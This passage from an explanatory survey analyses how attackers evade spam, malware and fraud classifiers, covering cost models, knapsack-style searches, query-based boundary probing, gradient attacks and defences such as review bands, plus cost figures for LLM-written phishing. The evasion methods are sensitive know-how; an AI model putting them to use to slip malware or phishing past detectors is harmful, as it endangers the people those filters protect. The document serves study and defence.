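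Other feature vectors match a file that no longer works. Removing one JavaScript tag barely changes the feature values, but it can disable the attack. Filling a program with instructions that do nothing can change the values a great deal, yet it takes almost no effort. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* that changing an Android app's GPS sensor feature from 1 to 0 doesn't stop the app's code from using the sensor.

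Tong and colleagues tested whether feature-space costs are a good enough substitute for these practicalities. If simulated feature changes resemble real attacks, a detector trained on the simulated ones should also withstand the real ones. Their simulated attacker minimises score plus cost, as in Li and colleagues' simpler objective, with a cost of λ Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|². When features take only the values 0 and 1, the cost is λ for each changed feature. At λ = 0.005, the setting they mostly used, 200 changes cost as much as one point of score. They let this attacker evade the detector, added the resulting examples to the training data, retrained the detector, and repeated.

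For the real attack, Tong and colleagues used EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in actual PDF files and checks that the altered files still behave maliciously. They ran it on 100 malicious files they had not used for retraining. Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, classify files by their internal structure. SL2013 records which of 6,087 paths to objects inside the file are present, and Hidost merges paths with similar meanings, which leaves 961. PDFRate uses 135 features of the file's content and metadata, and they tested it with numerical features and with yes/no features.

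They then repeated the simulation but held the conserved features fixed. A feature is conserved if changing it on its own would stop the malicious file from working, such as the path to a script that runs when the file opens. An automatic procedure found eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for the yes/no version of PDFRate. The table shows the share of the 100 files for which EvadeML failed.

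| Detector | Original | Retrained on simulated changes | Same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes/no | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Holding a feature fixed amounts to giving it an infinite weight, which the weighted-sum cost used by Nelson and Rubinstein's group doesn't allow. For SL2013, holding eight of its 6,087 features fixed removed most of the difference between simulated and real attacks. It also improved the detector's performance on ordinary files. Earlier training had simulated an attacker who could erase the essential parts of his own malware. This fitted the detectors to files that couldn't work, so they caught less unaltered malware at very low false-positive rates.

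Hidost merges equivalent features, much as Li and Vorobeychik recommend for words, but this didn't protect it. EvadeML evaded Hidost more often than it evaded SL2013, although the two detectors also use different numbers of features, so the merging may not explain the difference.

A designer can't find the conserved features by picking the ones that best separate malicious files from benign ones. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to pick the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and the resulting detector was easy to evade. Strong predictors often reflect carelessness, such as leaving out the author's name, which an attacker can correct with almost no effort. Expert judgement was unreliable too. An expert would probably choose the features that involve JavaScript, but when only those were held fixed, SL2013 withstood every attack while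 Hidost withstood only 53%.

The conserved features also don't make a good detector by themselves. A classifier using only the eight conserved features from SL2013 resisted EvadeML completely, but when set to flag 4% of innocent files, it missed 11% of unaltered malicious ones. A later attack disguised the names of essential objects so that PDFRate's software no longer recognised them, and it defeated a classifier built only on conserved features every time. The version trained on simulated changes with those features fixed still caught 98%.

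Simulating attacks with a crude cost function also covers many attacks that a single real attack program doesn't try. Tong and colleagues tested detectors against MalGAN, an attack program that only adds features, and assumed that its changes could be made in real files without building any. Most of the detectors trained on attacks from another program, EvadeML, caught nothing that MalGAN produced, while those trained on simulated changes with conserved features fixed caught all of it.

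### The same test on Android apps

Berger and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Drebin, a malware detector that records which components, permissions and commands an Android app contains, and on a neural network using the same features. They retrained three versions of each detector, one on real disguised apps, one on changes chosen by the same kind of simulated attacker with no features held fixed, and one on random feature changes with no cost function. The table shows how many of 100 disguised malicious apps each version caught.

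| Detector and disguise | Original | Retrained on the real disguise | Retrained on priced changes | Retrained on random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, some suspicious commands and text | 65 | 90 | 80 | 69 |
| Drebin, encrypted text | 80 | 92 | 78 | 85 |
| Drebin, all permission requests | 42 | 88 | 53 | 55 |
| Drebin, some permission requests | 47 | 84 | 59 | 53 |
| Neural network, some suspicious commands and text | 77 | 80 | 74 | 78 |
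| Neural network, encrypted text | 84 | 84 | 84 | 83 |
| Neural network, all permission requests | 61 | 88 | 50 | 62 |
| Neural network, some permission requests | 59 | 81 | 51 | 63 |

Training on the real disguise should work best, since the detector is then tested on the same attack. More surprisingly, choosing changes by cost was hardly better than choosing them at random. It beat random choice in only three of the eight rows, and in four rows it left the detector worse off than no retraining. Some of these differences amount to two or three apps and could easily be due to chance, but the neural network's losses on permission requests are larger. Across all their experiments, which also covered the MaMaDroid detector, Berger and colleagues found a gap of up to 96% between real and simulated training.

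The permission disguises show that assigning a cost to each feature can make an easy change look too costly. An attacker can hide every permission request in an app with a single automatic replacement. With equal weights, hiding thirty requests costs thirty times as much as hiding one, so the simulated attacker will tend to avoid a change that a real attacker can make with almost no effort. Holding essential features fixed wouldn't correct this, because the assigned cost is already too high. It would be better to assign costs to the operations an attacker can perform and then work out which features each operation changes.

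For spam, Tong and colleagues suggest that a web link or an attachment might count as conserved. Words are harder to classify as conserved, because a spammer can usually say the same thing differently, and doing so has become easier.

### What a rewrite costs now

Evading a phishing detector can require changing only a few words. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports attacks on five detectors, using messages that averaged 43 words. The attacks changed between 5% and 20% of the words on average, or roughly two to eight words per message. They succeeded against 44% to 91% of the messages that the detectors had originally classified correctly. Attacks on the detector that was fooled least often also changed the fewest words.

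Language models can make such changes, or write a whole new text, cheaply. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) reports costs for a task outside spam, in which one model rewrites news summaries so that they appear to come from another model. A thousand rewrites cost $0.012 in computing time on a rented consumer graphics card and $0.33 on a datacentre card, excluding the one-off expense of training the rewriting model. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that writing a new phishing email tailored to an individual costs $0.002 to $0.004 with a commercial model, and less than one cent even in the most expensive setting.

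These figures give only an idea of scale, because researchers calculated them from hardware and software prices rather than a working spammer's accounts, and a news summary may be longer or shorter than a sales pitch. A separate text for each of a million recipients would cost $12 on the consumer card, $330 on the datacentre card, and $2,000 to $4,000 at the price of the tailored emails. The bulk mailer who earns $300 per million messages could afford only the $12 option. To break even on the text alone at 15 responses per million, he would need a profit per response of $0.80, $22, or $133 to $267, respectively.

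But a thousand versions, each sent to a thousand people, would be enough, and they would cost between about one cent and four dollars in total. He paid a writer $50 for one version. This nearly eliminates the labour part of his manipulation cost but leaves the $100 in lost sales. For a fraudster who writes to a few chosen people and hopes to take thousands of dollars from one of them, the price of the text is negligible either way.

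## Finding the cheapest change that gets through

Once every change has been assigned a cost, the spammer has to find the combination with the lowest total cost that gets his message past the filter. With four possible edits he can check all sixteen combinations by hand, but with forty there are about a trillion. How he searches depends on whether he knows the filter's weights or can only send test messages and see which arrive.

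### A knapsack of edits

Dalvi and colleagues assume that he knows the weights. They write his problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables can take only whole-number values. For each feature i and each new value v it could take, let cᵢᵥ be the cost of the change and dᵢᵥ the amount by which it lowers the score. The variable δᵢᵥ is 1 if he makes the change and 0 if he doesn't. He has to

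minimise Σ cᵢᵥ δᵢᵥ

subject to Σ dᵢᵥ δᵢᵥ ≥ gap(x)

with at most one new value per feature. For the message with a gap of 5 and four possible edits, this becomes

minimise 4r + p + 2k + s

subject to 3r + 2p + 2k + s ≥ 5

where r, p, k and s are 1 if he rewords the offer, pads the message, cuts a spam word or changes the subject line.

This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker has items of various weights and values and wants to pack the most valuable set that the knapsack can hold. Equivalently, the hiker can choose the least valuable set to leave behind, as long as it weighs at least as much as the excess, the amount by which all the items together exceed the knapsack's capacity. The spammer's changes correspond to the items left behind. The fall in score from each change corresponds to an item's weight, the cost of the change to its value, and the gap to the excess.

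The knapsack problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Any knapsack problem can be rewritten as a message to edit, so the spammer's problem is NP-hard too.

### Filling in a table

In practice the spammer can get around this by rounding. If he measures scores in small whole steps, he can use dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and reuses the answers. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least w using only the first i edits. Either he skips edit i, or he pays for it and leaves the earlier edits to supply the rest:

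F(i, w) = min { F(i − 1, w), cᵢ + F(i − 1, w − dᵢ) }

The cost is zero once w is zero or less, and infinite if w is positive and he has no edits left. For the four-edit message, the table fills up like this:

| Edits available | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword | 4 | 4 | 4 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Reword, pad | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reword, pad, cut | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
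| All four | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The answer is in the bottom right corner. Without a new subject line, the cheapest way to lower the score by 5 is to reword and pad, at a cost of 5. A new subject line lowers the score by 1 at a cost of 1. The row above shows that padding and cutting can lower it by the remaining 4 at a cost of 3, which brings the total cost to 4.

The number of steps is at most proportional to W × Σ|Xᵢ|, where W is the gap measured in rounding units and |Xᵢ| is the number of values feature i can take. For a filter with 290,000 yes/no features, as in Lowd and Meek's experiments, and a gap of 5 rounded to hundredths, that gives 500 × 580,000, or 290 million simple steps, which a modern computer can do in seconds. Each extra decimal place multiplies the number of steps by ten, so the method is fast only because the spammer doesn't need many decimal places. Rounding can put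 a combination very close to the threshold on the wrong side, but he can guard against that by rounding the gap up and the effect of each edit down.

In Dalvi and colleagues' spam experiments, the search took less than 5 milliseconds per email when cost was counted per word or the spammer swapped synonyms. When cost was counted per character, it took about 500 milliseconds, and longer for emails whose log odds of being spam were above 50. NP-hardness therefore gives a linear filter no real protection, and it is the cost of the edits that deters the spammer. The method depends on the score being a sum. For other classifiers, attackers use searches such as following the score's gradient or finding the shortest path through a graph of possible changes.

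### When a simple rule is enough

If all edits cost the same, the spammer can skip the table and make edits in order of how much they lower the score, stopping when the message passes. No other set of the same size lowers the score further, so no smaller set would have been enough. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer uses this greedy rule to choose words when each added word costs one unit.

When edits differ in cost, the natural rule is to start with those that lower the score most per unit of cost. For the four-edit message, that means padding (2 points per unit), then cutting and the subject line (1 each), which is the best combination. The rule can fail when the last edit lowers the score more than necessary. Suppose the gap were 3 and cutting a word cost 1.9 instead of 2. The rule would choose padding and cutting, which lower the score by 4 at a cost of 2.9, although padding and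 a new subject line would lower it by the required 3 at a cost of 2.

The same ratio gives a quick test for messages that aren't worth editing. Since padding is the most efficient edit and yields 2 points per unit, closing a gap of 5 must cost at least 5/2 = 2.5, whatever the combination. If the gain is below 2.5, no edit pays. In general, the spammer should leave the message alone if

max (dᵢᵥ / cᵢᵥ) < gap(x) / gain

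The test never rules out a profitable evasion, but it misses some unprofitable ones. The true minimum cost here is 4, so a spammer with a gain of 3 has to fill in the table to learn that he should give up. The test helps most with large gaps, for which the table takes longest to fill in. With a gain of 20, a cost of 1 per word and a strongest word worth 3 points, he can discard every message with a gap above 60 without filling in the table.

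Dalvi and colleagues give another shortcut for when costs take only a few values. Among edits with the same cost, the spammer always prefers the strongest, so at each cost he can ignore all but the strongest few that together would close the gap.

### Searching with test messages

Lowd and Meek assume that the spammer doesn't know the filter's weights. He starts with three messages: his ideal sales pitch, one that the filter flags, and one that it passes. He can test any message on the filter, and each test counts as one query. Cost is again a weighted sum of changes.

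An attacker can't expect to find the exact minimum evasion cost by querying the classifier, so Lowd and Meek ask for a message that gets through at no more than k times that cost. They call a type of classifier k-learnable if some method always finds such a message with polynomially many queries, meaning that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and the length of the classifier's description.

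Some classifiers fail this requirement. If a classifier flags everything except two particular messages, and the spammer already has the higher-cost one, he can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. Others are very easy to attack. If a filter flags exactly those messages that contain "free" and "offer" but not "meeting", the spammer can take a flagged message and flip one feature at a time. Whenever the verdict changes, he has found one of the filter's conditions, and he needs only one query per feature to find them all.

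#### Features that vary continuously

For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek prove that the spammer can get within any factor 1 + ε of the minimum. He starts with the flagged message and changes its features one by one to match the passing message until the verdict flips. The last feature he changed must have a nonzero weight. He repeatedly halves the range of that feature to find a message almost exactly on the threshold, then moves a known distance away from the threshold.

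He then tests how far he must move each of the other features to flip the verdict again. If one feature has to move half as far as another, its weight is twice as large. Each measurement is quick because every query halves the remaining range, so ten more queries make it about a thousand times more precise.

Once the attacker knows the weights, he changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, because changing any other feature would lower the score by less for the same cost. If the spammer in the example could add unlimited padding, lowering the score by 2 points per unit of cost, he would close the 5-point gap with padding alone at a cost of 2.5, which is the lower bound from the pruning test.

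#### Features that are present or absent

A yes/no filter checks only whether a word is present, so repeating a word has no further effect and the spammer can run out of words to add. The spammer also can't measure a word's weight by changing its feature gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Suppose the word in question has a weight of one half and all the other words have whole-number weights. It can tip the verdict only in a message where the other words' weights add up exactly to the threshold, and finding such a set of words is a hard problem called subset sum.

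Yet if every change costs the same, the spammer can still find a message that costs at most twice the minimum. He starts with the message that passes and lists its differences from his ideal pitch. Then he repeats two steps for as long as the message keeps passing:

- undo any single change that turns out to be unnecessary
- replace any two changes with one new change

Suppose that the passing version of the four-edit message contains all four edits and that each costs 1. The spammer undoes the rewording, and the message still passes. If he undid any of the other three edits, it would be blocked. But he can replace two of them, the cutting and the subject line, with the rewording, which leaves only rewording and padding. No single edit would be enough, so he has reached the minimum of two, without learning how much any edit helps the message pass. At the original costs, though, that replacement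 would have raised his total from 4 to 5, and the guarantee doesn't cover unequal costs.

To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose four changes would be enough to close a gap G and the spammer is using nine. Since he can't undo any of them, any eight of the nine lower the score by less than G. Divide eight of them into four pairs, and at least one pair must contribute less than G/4. Meanwhile, at least one of the four best changes must contribute G/4 or more. Swapping that change for the weak pair leaves him with eight changes and a message that still passes, so he can't get stuck at nine. (If he is already using that change, the proof compares only the changes that the two messages don't share.)

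### How many test messages it took

Lowd and Meek tried this on their two Hotmail-trained filters, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list. To reduce the number of queries, their program recorded changes that had failed and tested only some of the possible pairs.

| Words available | Filter | Median queries | Most queries | Median cost relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
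| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 1.136 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 119,000 | 646,000 | 1.167 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 25,000 | 656,000 | 1.105 |
| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 10,000 | 95,000 | 1.108 |
| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 755,000 | 1.120 |
| 1,000 at random | Maximum entropy | 9,000 | 78,000 | 1.158 |

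The search usually came within 17% of the minimum, and the worst result was 50% above it, compared with a proven limit of 100%. The search needed more queries against naive Bayes because evading it takes more changes, and the program has to test each one.

Whether these numbers are practical depends on how fast the spammer can send tests. At one test a minute, the median search with the full dictionary would take six months against naive Bayes. Searching only the common words would take 17 days against naive Bayes and a week against maximum entropy. This adds eleven changes to the median message that evades naive Bayes but saves more than five months. The filter also has to stay the same during the search. Lowd and Meek leave open how the method would fare against a filter that retrains often, but a six-month search looks hopeless against one that retrains weekly. They also say that a spammer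 who knows something about email could manage with far fewer queries, because they designed the method to be simple to analyse.

### Evading without mapping the boundary

The method for continuous features works out the filter's weights and then uses them. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, show that an attacker can skip working out the weights, and that the classifier needn't be linear. They require only that one of its two classes be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two items in the class stays inside it. A linear filter qualifies because both its classes are convex. So does a network monitor that accepts everything within a certain distance of typical traffic and flags the rest.

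The problem is easier when the flagged class is convex. If cost is a weighted sum of the sizes of the feature changes, the items that cost at most C to reach form a diamond around the original. The diamond has four corners with two features, and 2D corners with D features. Each corner is reached by changing one feature in one direction until the cost is C. Every item inside the diamond is a weighted average of the corners, so if the classifier flags all the corners, it also flags everything inside, and the minimum evasion cost is at least C. If any corner passes, the minimum is at most C.

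The attacker can therefore search for the minimum itself. Suppose he has 1,000 features, knows that the minimum lies between 1 and 1,000, and wants to come within 10% of it. He tests the corners at a cost of about 32, the geometric mean of the two bounds, and replaces one of the bounds with the result. After seven rounds the bounds are within 6% of each other. In general the number of rounds is

L = log₂ [ log₂(upper bound / lower bound) / log₂(1 + ε) ]

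rounded up. With 2,000 corners per round he needs at most 14,000 queries. A refined version, which searches one direction for several steps before checking the others, brings the growth down from L × D to L + √L × D. With L = 7, however, the proven limit is still about 14,000, so the refinement only lowers the guarantee for an attacker who wants much more precision. Nelson and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than D or L queries, whichever is larger, which is 1,000 here.

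At the end of the search, the attacker knows almost nothing about the classifier except how it labeled some corners. To reconstruct the boundary, he would have to keep querying until all the classifiers consistent with the answers agreed almost everywhere. For convex classes in general, the number of queries this takes can grow exponentially with the number of features. To evade the classifier, he needs only one item whose cost is low enough under every classifier still consistent with the answers, even if those classifiers disagree about everything else. Making the boundary complicated far from any attack therefore doesn't help a defender against this search.

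If the innocent class is the convex one, as with the network monitor, the cheapest passing item may not be at a corner, so Nelson and colleagues use a random walk through the innocent class and repeatedly cut away the parts that cost too much. The number of queries in each round grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. That is polynomial, but with 100 features the fifth power is ten billion, so the result is of little use to a real attacker.

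The number of queries also depends on how cost is measured. If cost is straight-line distance instead of a weighted sum, the items within a given cost form a ball, which has no corners to test, and the number of queries can grow exponentially even if the flagged class is convex. With a weighted sum, there may in practice be no email or file that matches a corner, where one feature has changed a great deal and the others not at all.

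### When queries cost money or attract attention

These results count every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that a flagged query often costs far more than one that passes, because the operator may suspend the account or block the address. They propose to measure an attack by

total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged

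where c₀ covers routine expenses such as bandwidth. They found that the classifier flagged at least half the queries in each of the existing image attacks they measured. Their redesigned versions reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but some needed many more queries in total.

An attacker can get flagged less often by making more queries. Suppose he is looking for a threshold among 100 possible positions. Repeatedly halving the range takes seven queries, and the classifier will flag about half of them. Starting from the safe side and moving one position at a time takes about 50 queries on average, but only the last is flagged. The slower approach is better if being flagged hurts him more than about 17 times as much as an ordinary query.

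Ignoring the unflagged queries is also a mistake. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), attacks designed only to avoid being flagged can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and the unflagged queries can cost more in total. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), such attacks may not be stealthy at all, since even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

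A spammer pays the search cost on top of the manipulation cost, but only once per message design. Suppose each test message costs one cent, and each flagged one costs another five cents in replacement accounts. If the filter flags half of 10,000 tests, the search costs $350. That is more than the $300 a bulk mailer might earn from a million recipients, but only about 12% of the $3,000 he would earn from ten million. A fraudster who writes to a handful of people can't spread the cost over so many messages.

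Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. The preprint *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites an example, though not from an evasion attack. Anthropic reported about sixteen million exchanges with its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. It attributed them to three competitors that were copying the models' abilities.

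### Defending against two kinds of attacker at once

Gaikwad asks how a classifier should respond when it can abstain, for example by sending a transaction to manual review. He distinguishes a gaming attacker, who knows the classifier and wants an accepted item close to the boundary, from a learning attacker, who wants to locate the boundary. His example is a fraud filter that accepts transactions with a risk score below some threshold and may send 30% of ordinary traffic to review. The filter can select those transactions at random or select the ones closest to the threshold.

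Reviewing the closest transactions works much better against the gaming attacker. If the band under review is at least as wide as the region he is aiming for, he never gets an acceptance there, whereas random review still accepts 70% of his attempts. But a learning attacker who sees a transaction go to review learns that the threshold is nearby. Gaikwad proves that he needs roughly d/ε queries to reconstruct the boundary with an error of ε under random review in the worst case, and roughly d log(1/ε) when the filter reviews a narrow band. Here d measures how flexible the classifier is, and for a linear filter it is the number of features plus one. For an error of 1%, ignoring constants, that is 100 queries per unit of d under random review and about 7 under narrow-band review.

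Gaikwad says that this gap is a worst case. It disappears, for instance, for linear classifiers when the data follow a bell curve or a similar distribution. His proofs suggest that the gap is even more limited. The fast rate comes from a search along fixed directions, in which every ordinary verdict already halves the remaining range. An attacker facing random review could run the same search and repeat any query that went to review. At a review rate of 30%, he would need only about 1.4 times as many queries. The proof of the slow rate depends on how rarely a query lands on certain unusual items. That fits an attacker who has to take his queries from ordinary traffic, but one who can write his own, like Lowd and Meek's spammer, could test those items directly.

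The fast rate assumes that the band is about as narrow as the error the attacker will accept. With a wider band, he learns from a review only that the boundary is within the band's width, so he can't locate it as precisely unless he finds the band's exact edge. A wide band also stops the gaming attacker, so the two aims conflict less than the main result implies.

The experiments don't settle the matter, because they didn't test what a learner gains from seeing which items go to review. The classifier in them returned each verdict with the nearest item on the other side of the boundary, which reveals much more. Gaikwad reports in the abstract that this took up to 200 times fewer queries than a published attack using verdicts alone, but the 200 comes from a comparison with random queries. He ran the published attack on only one dataset, where his method's error was three to six times lower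 for the same number of queries.

He also simulated gaming attackers on two datasets. They always succeeded against random review at 30% and never succeeded against a review band. But he set the band to cover 90% of the test pool, and no bank could manually review that share of its transactions. Mixing the two rules loses most of the band's protection. If the filter uses the band for half its answers and random review for the other half, a gaming attacker is accepted after about three attempts on average.

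A review band raises a spammer's minimum evasion cost, however he learned about the filter. Suppose the filter holds for review any message that scores less than one point below the threshold. The spammer with the four-edit message must now lower the score by 6, which raises his minimum cost from 4 to 6. If his gain is 5, evasion is no longer worthwhile. The drawback is that the filter also delays every innocent message that scores in the same range.

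## Budgets for changes and limits on the number of steps

A spammer won't spend more on changing a message than he gains from getting it past the filter. With Dalvi and colleagues' gain of 20 and cost of 1 per added word, he will add at most 20 words, and a larger gain would raise that limit. A cost budget stays fixed regardless of the gain, so a spammer with $50 can't buy a $60 rewrite, even if it would earn him $300. A step limit caps the number of separate changes, whatever each one costs.

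### What each ceiling rules out

In the four-edit message, the gap to close is 5. Rewording lowers the score by 3, and each of the other edits lowers it by at most 2. The table shows how a step limit affects the spammer's options.

| Edits allowed | Cheapest version that passes | Cost | Payoff with a gain of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | – |
| 2 | Reword, pad | 5 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | Pad, cut, subject line | 4 | 0.5 |

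No single edit lowers the score by more than 3, so a spammer limited to one edit can't get through. With two edits, he must include rewording, which raises the minimum evasion cost from 4 to 5. If his gain is 4.5, the three-edit version is worth making but the two-edit version isn't, so a limit of two edits keeps him out. A cost budget of 4 allows the three-edit version but rules out the two-edit one. Under both limits he can't get through, although either limit alone would allow one of the two versions.

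For a linear filter, he can handle both limits with a small change to the table-filling method. He now records the lowest cost of reducing the score by w with at most k edits:

F(i, w, k) = min { F(i − 1, w, k), cᵢ + F(i − 1, w − dᵢ, k − 1) }

A limit of 20 edits makes the table 20 times as large. For the filter with 290,000 features, the computation takes 5.8 billion simple steps instead of 290 million, which is still practical.

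A fixed step limit is hard to justify if every change costs the same small amount, because a spammer willing to make ten changes has no reason to refuse an eleventh. The limit makes more sense as an approximation of a cost that rises steeply with the number of changes. If k substitutions cost k²/10, a spammer with a gain of 10 breaks even at ten substitutions, and doubling his gain raises the break-even point only to about fourteen. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives reasons of this kind for limiting an attacker's changes. A heavily altered spam message conveys its pitch less well, and a malicious PDF file with many added objects takes longer to transmit, so it infects fewer people.

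They also describe a method of evasion that cost may have helped to end. In 2006, spammers began sending their text as images, which text filters couldn't read. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added visual noise to defeat it, and researchers turned to classifiers that use visual features. Image spam has since declined. The cause is debatable, but images took longer to generate than text and used more bandwidth, which limited how many a spammer could send.

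### How a step limit shrinks the search

Suppose a filter looks for 50 words that a message doesn't contain, and the spammer can only insert words. If he may insert at most one, he can send 51 different messages, counting the original. With at most two insertions there are 1,276, and with at most three there are 20,876. Without a limit there are 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

This makes little difference for a linear filter, where the spammer can rank the words by their effect. If the score isn't a simple sum, trying every message may be the only way to be certain that none gets through. At a thousand messages a second, a defender could check all 20,876 messages allowed by the three-word limit in 21 seconds, but without a limit, checking every message would take about 36,000 years. A spammer who sends one test message a minute would need two weeks to try the 20,876.

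This works with a realistic vocabulary only if the limit is very low. With the 23,000 dictionary words from Lowd and Meek's experiments, two insertions allow about 265 million messages, and three allow two trillion.

### Graphs of allowed moves

Often an attacker can't combine changes freely. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) represent the attacker's options as a graph. Each node is an item the attacker could produce, and each arrow is a possible change, labelled with its cost. The cost of a series of changes is the sum along the path, so the minimum evasion cost is the length of the shortest path from the original to any item that gets past the classifier. The modeller rules out a change by leaving out its arrow. An arrow can also run in one direction only, for example when the attacker can add objects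 to a PDF file but can't remove them.

Uniform-cost search finds the lowest-cost path by examining items in order of their cost. A* search, a standard refinement, adds an estimate of the remaining cost and examines items with the lowest total first. If the estimate is never too high, the first passing item the search selects has the lowest cost of any that pass. Kulynych and colleagues prove that, when costs are distances, the attacker can get such an estimate by solving an easier version of the problem in which features vary continuously.

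For a linear filter, the remaining gap divided by the best fall in score per unit of cost gives such an estimate. In the four-edit message, the best ratio is 2, from padding. Rewording first costs 4 and leaves a gap of 2, which costs at least 1 more to close, so the total is at least 5. A* finds the three-edit version at a cost of 4 first, so it never searches onwards from any of the eight combinations, out of sixteen, that include rewording.

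Kulynych and colleagues use a toy detector of Twitter bots to show why a plain search may be infeasible, but their bound on the size of the graph is very loose for this example. The detector has two features, the age of the account in days and the number of replies to its tweets, and each step raises or lowers one feature by one. For up to 30 steps, they bound the graph at 4³⁰ nodes, which would take 36 years to search at a nanosecond each. But 4³⁰ is the number of sequences of 30 steps, many of which lead to the same account. If each feature can move by at most 30 in either direction, there are only 61 × 61 = 3,721 different accounts, and a search that skips accounts it has already visited would cover them in about four microseconds. A plain search does become infeasible when there are many features. With ten such features, there would be about 7 × 10¹⁷ accounts, and the search would take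 more than 20 years.

Kireev and colleagues search a similar graph, in which each arrow changes one feature, but they give up the guarantee of finding the lowest-cost evasion. At each step, their attacker makes the change that moves the score most per unit of cost and discards the alternatives. Keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates took longer and gave the same success rate to the percentage point. However, this was a fairly easy test, because the attacker could change only the card type, email domain and device type in their card-fraud data, which left little more for a wider search to find.

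Research on strategic classification uses a simpler version called a manipulation graph. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026), an arrow from x to x′ means that a person with features x can present himself as x′. The arrows have no costs, and he can follow only one. If the classifier rejects x but accepts at least one x′ he can reach, he moves to one that it accepts. Otherwise he stays at x.

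The difference matters when a spammer changes "free" to "gratuitous" and then to "needless". Kulynych and colleagues' graph allows both steps and counts the cost of each, whereas a manipulation graph allows the change to "needless" only if an arrow leads there directly from "free".

A modeller can turn costs and payoffs into a manipulation graph by drawing an arrow wherever the manipulation cost is below the gain. With a gain of 6, ten arrows leave the four-edit message, and two of them lead to versions that pass. With a gain of 3, only four arrows leave it, and none leads to a version that passes. The graph preserves whether the spammer can get through, but not the costs. The two passing versions cost 4 and 5 but are equally good in the graph, so the modeller needs a fixed rule for choosing between them.

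The maximum degree of a manipulation graph, which is the largest number of moves available from any one item, limits the attacker. For the message that lacks 50 words, a limit of one, two or three insertions gives 50, 1,275 or 20,875 moves. The degree affects how many mistakes a classifier may make while it learns to handle people who manipulate their features.

Hutton and colleagues assume that the learner knows the graph. They consider this natural when experts can list the possible moves, such as the ways a loan applicant can raise a credit score. But a designer of spam filters would have to list every rewording a spammer might try, which is hardly easier than estimating the spammer's costs.

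### Going as far as the budget allows

If the score changes smoothly with the features, an attacker can follow its slope instead of searching a graph. Biggio and colleagues first published an attack of this kind in 2013. It solves

min over x′ of g(x′), subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max

where g is the score measured from the threshold, d is the distance between the original and altered items, and d_max is the budget. The attack repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a step exceeds the budget, the attack moves the item back to the edge of the permitted region. It stops when further steps bring almost no improvement.

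This can go wrong in regions where the classifier had no training examples. The score there may be flat, which leaves the attack stuck with an item that the classifier still flags. If the attacker is working from a substitute classifier, its score in such a region may also be a poor guide to the real one's. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that pulls the item towards places where innocent items are common:

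min over x′ of g(x′) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x′, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n known innocent items xᵢ. The parameter h sets how quickly an innocent item's pull fades with distance, and λ sets the pull's weight relative to the score. In the experiments with PDF files, h was 10, λ was 500 and n was at most 50. With 50 innocent files, one that differs from the altered file by 10 keywords lowers the objective by about 3.7, and one that differs by 50 keywords lowers it by about 0.07.

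One experiment altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a classifier took it for a 7. Without the added term, the altered image fooled the classifier but barely resembled a 7, while including the term made it look like a mixture of the two digits.

The pull uses up some of the budget, because the item no longer takes the most direct route past the classifier. Biggio and colleagues warn in their 2014 chapter that it can also steer the attack away from unusual items that would have evaded the classifier, which matters most when the budget is small.

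### Detection against budget

An evaluator can repeat the attack with larger and larger budgets and plot the share of malicious items that the classifier still detects. The more slowly the curve falls, the more secure the classifier. If the attack always finds the lowest-cost evasion, the curve's height at a budget B is the share of items whose minimum evasion cost is above B. A weaker attack misses some evasions, so its curve is too high and overstates the classifier's security.

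Biggio and colleagues drew such curves for detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 innocent files, each represented by its counts of about 100 keywords. They set each detector to flag 0.5% of innocent files, so that none could look secure merely by flagging more files. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but couldn't remove any.

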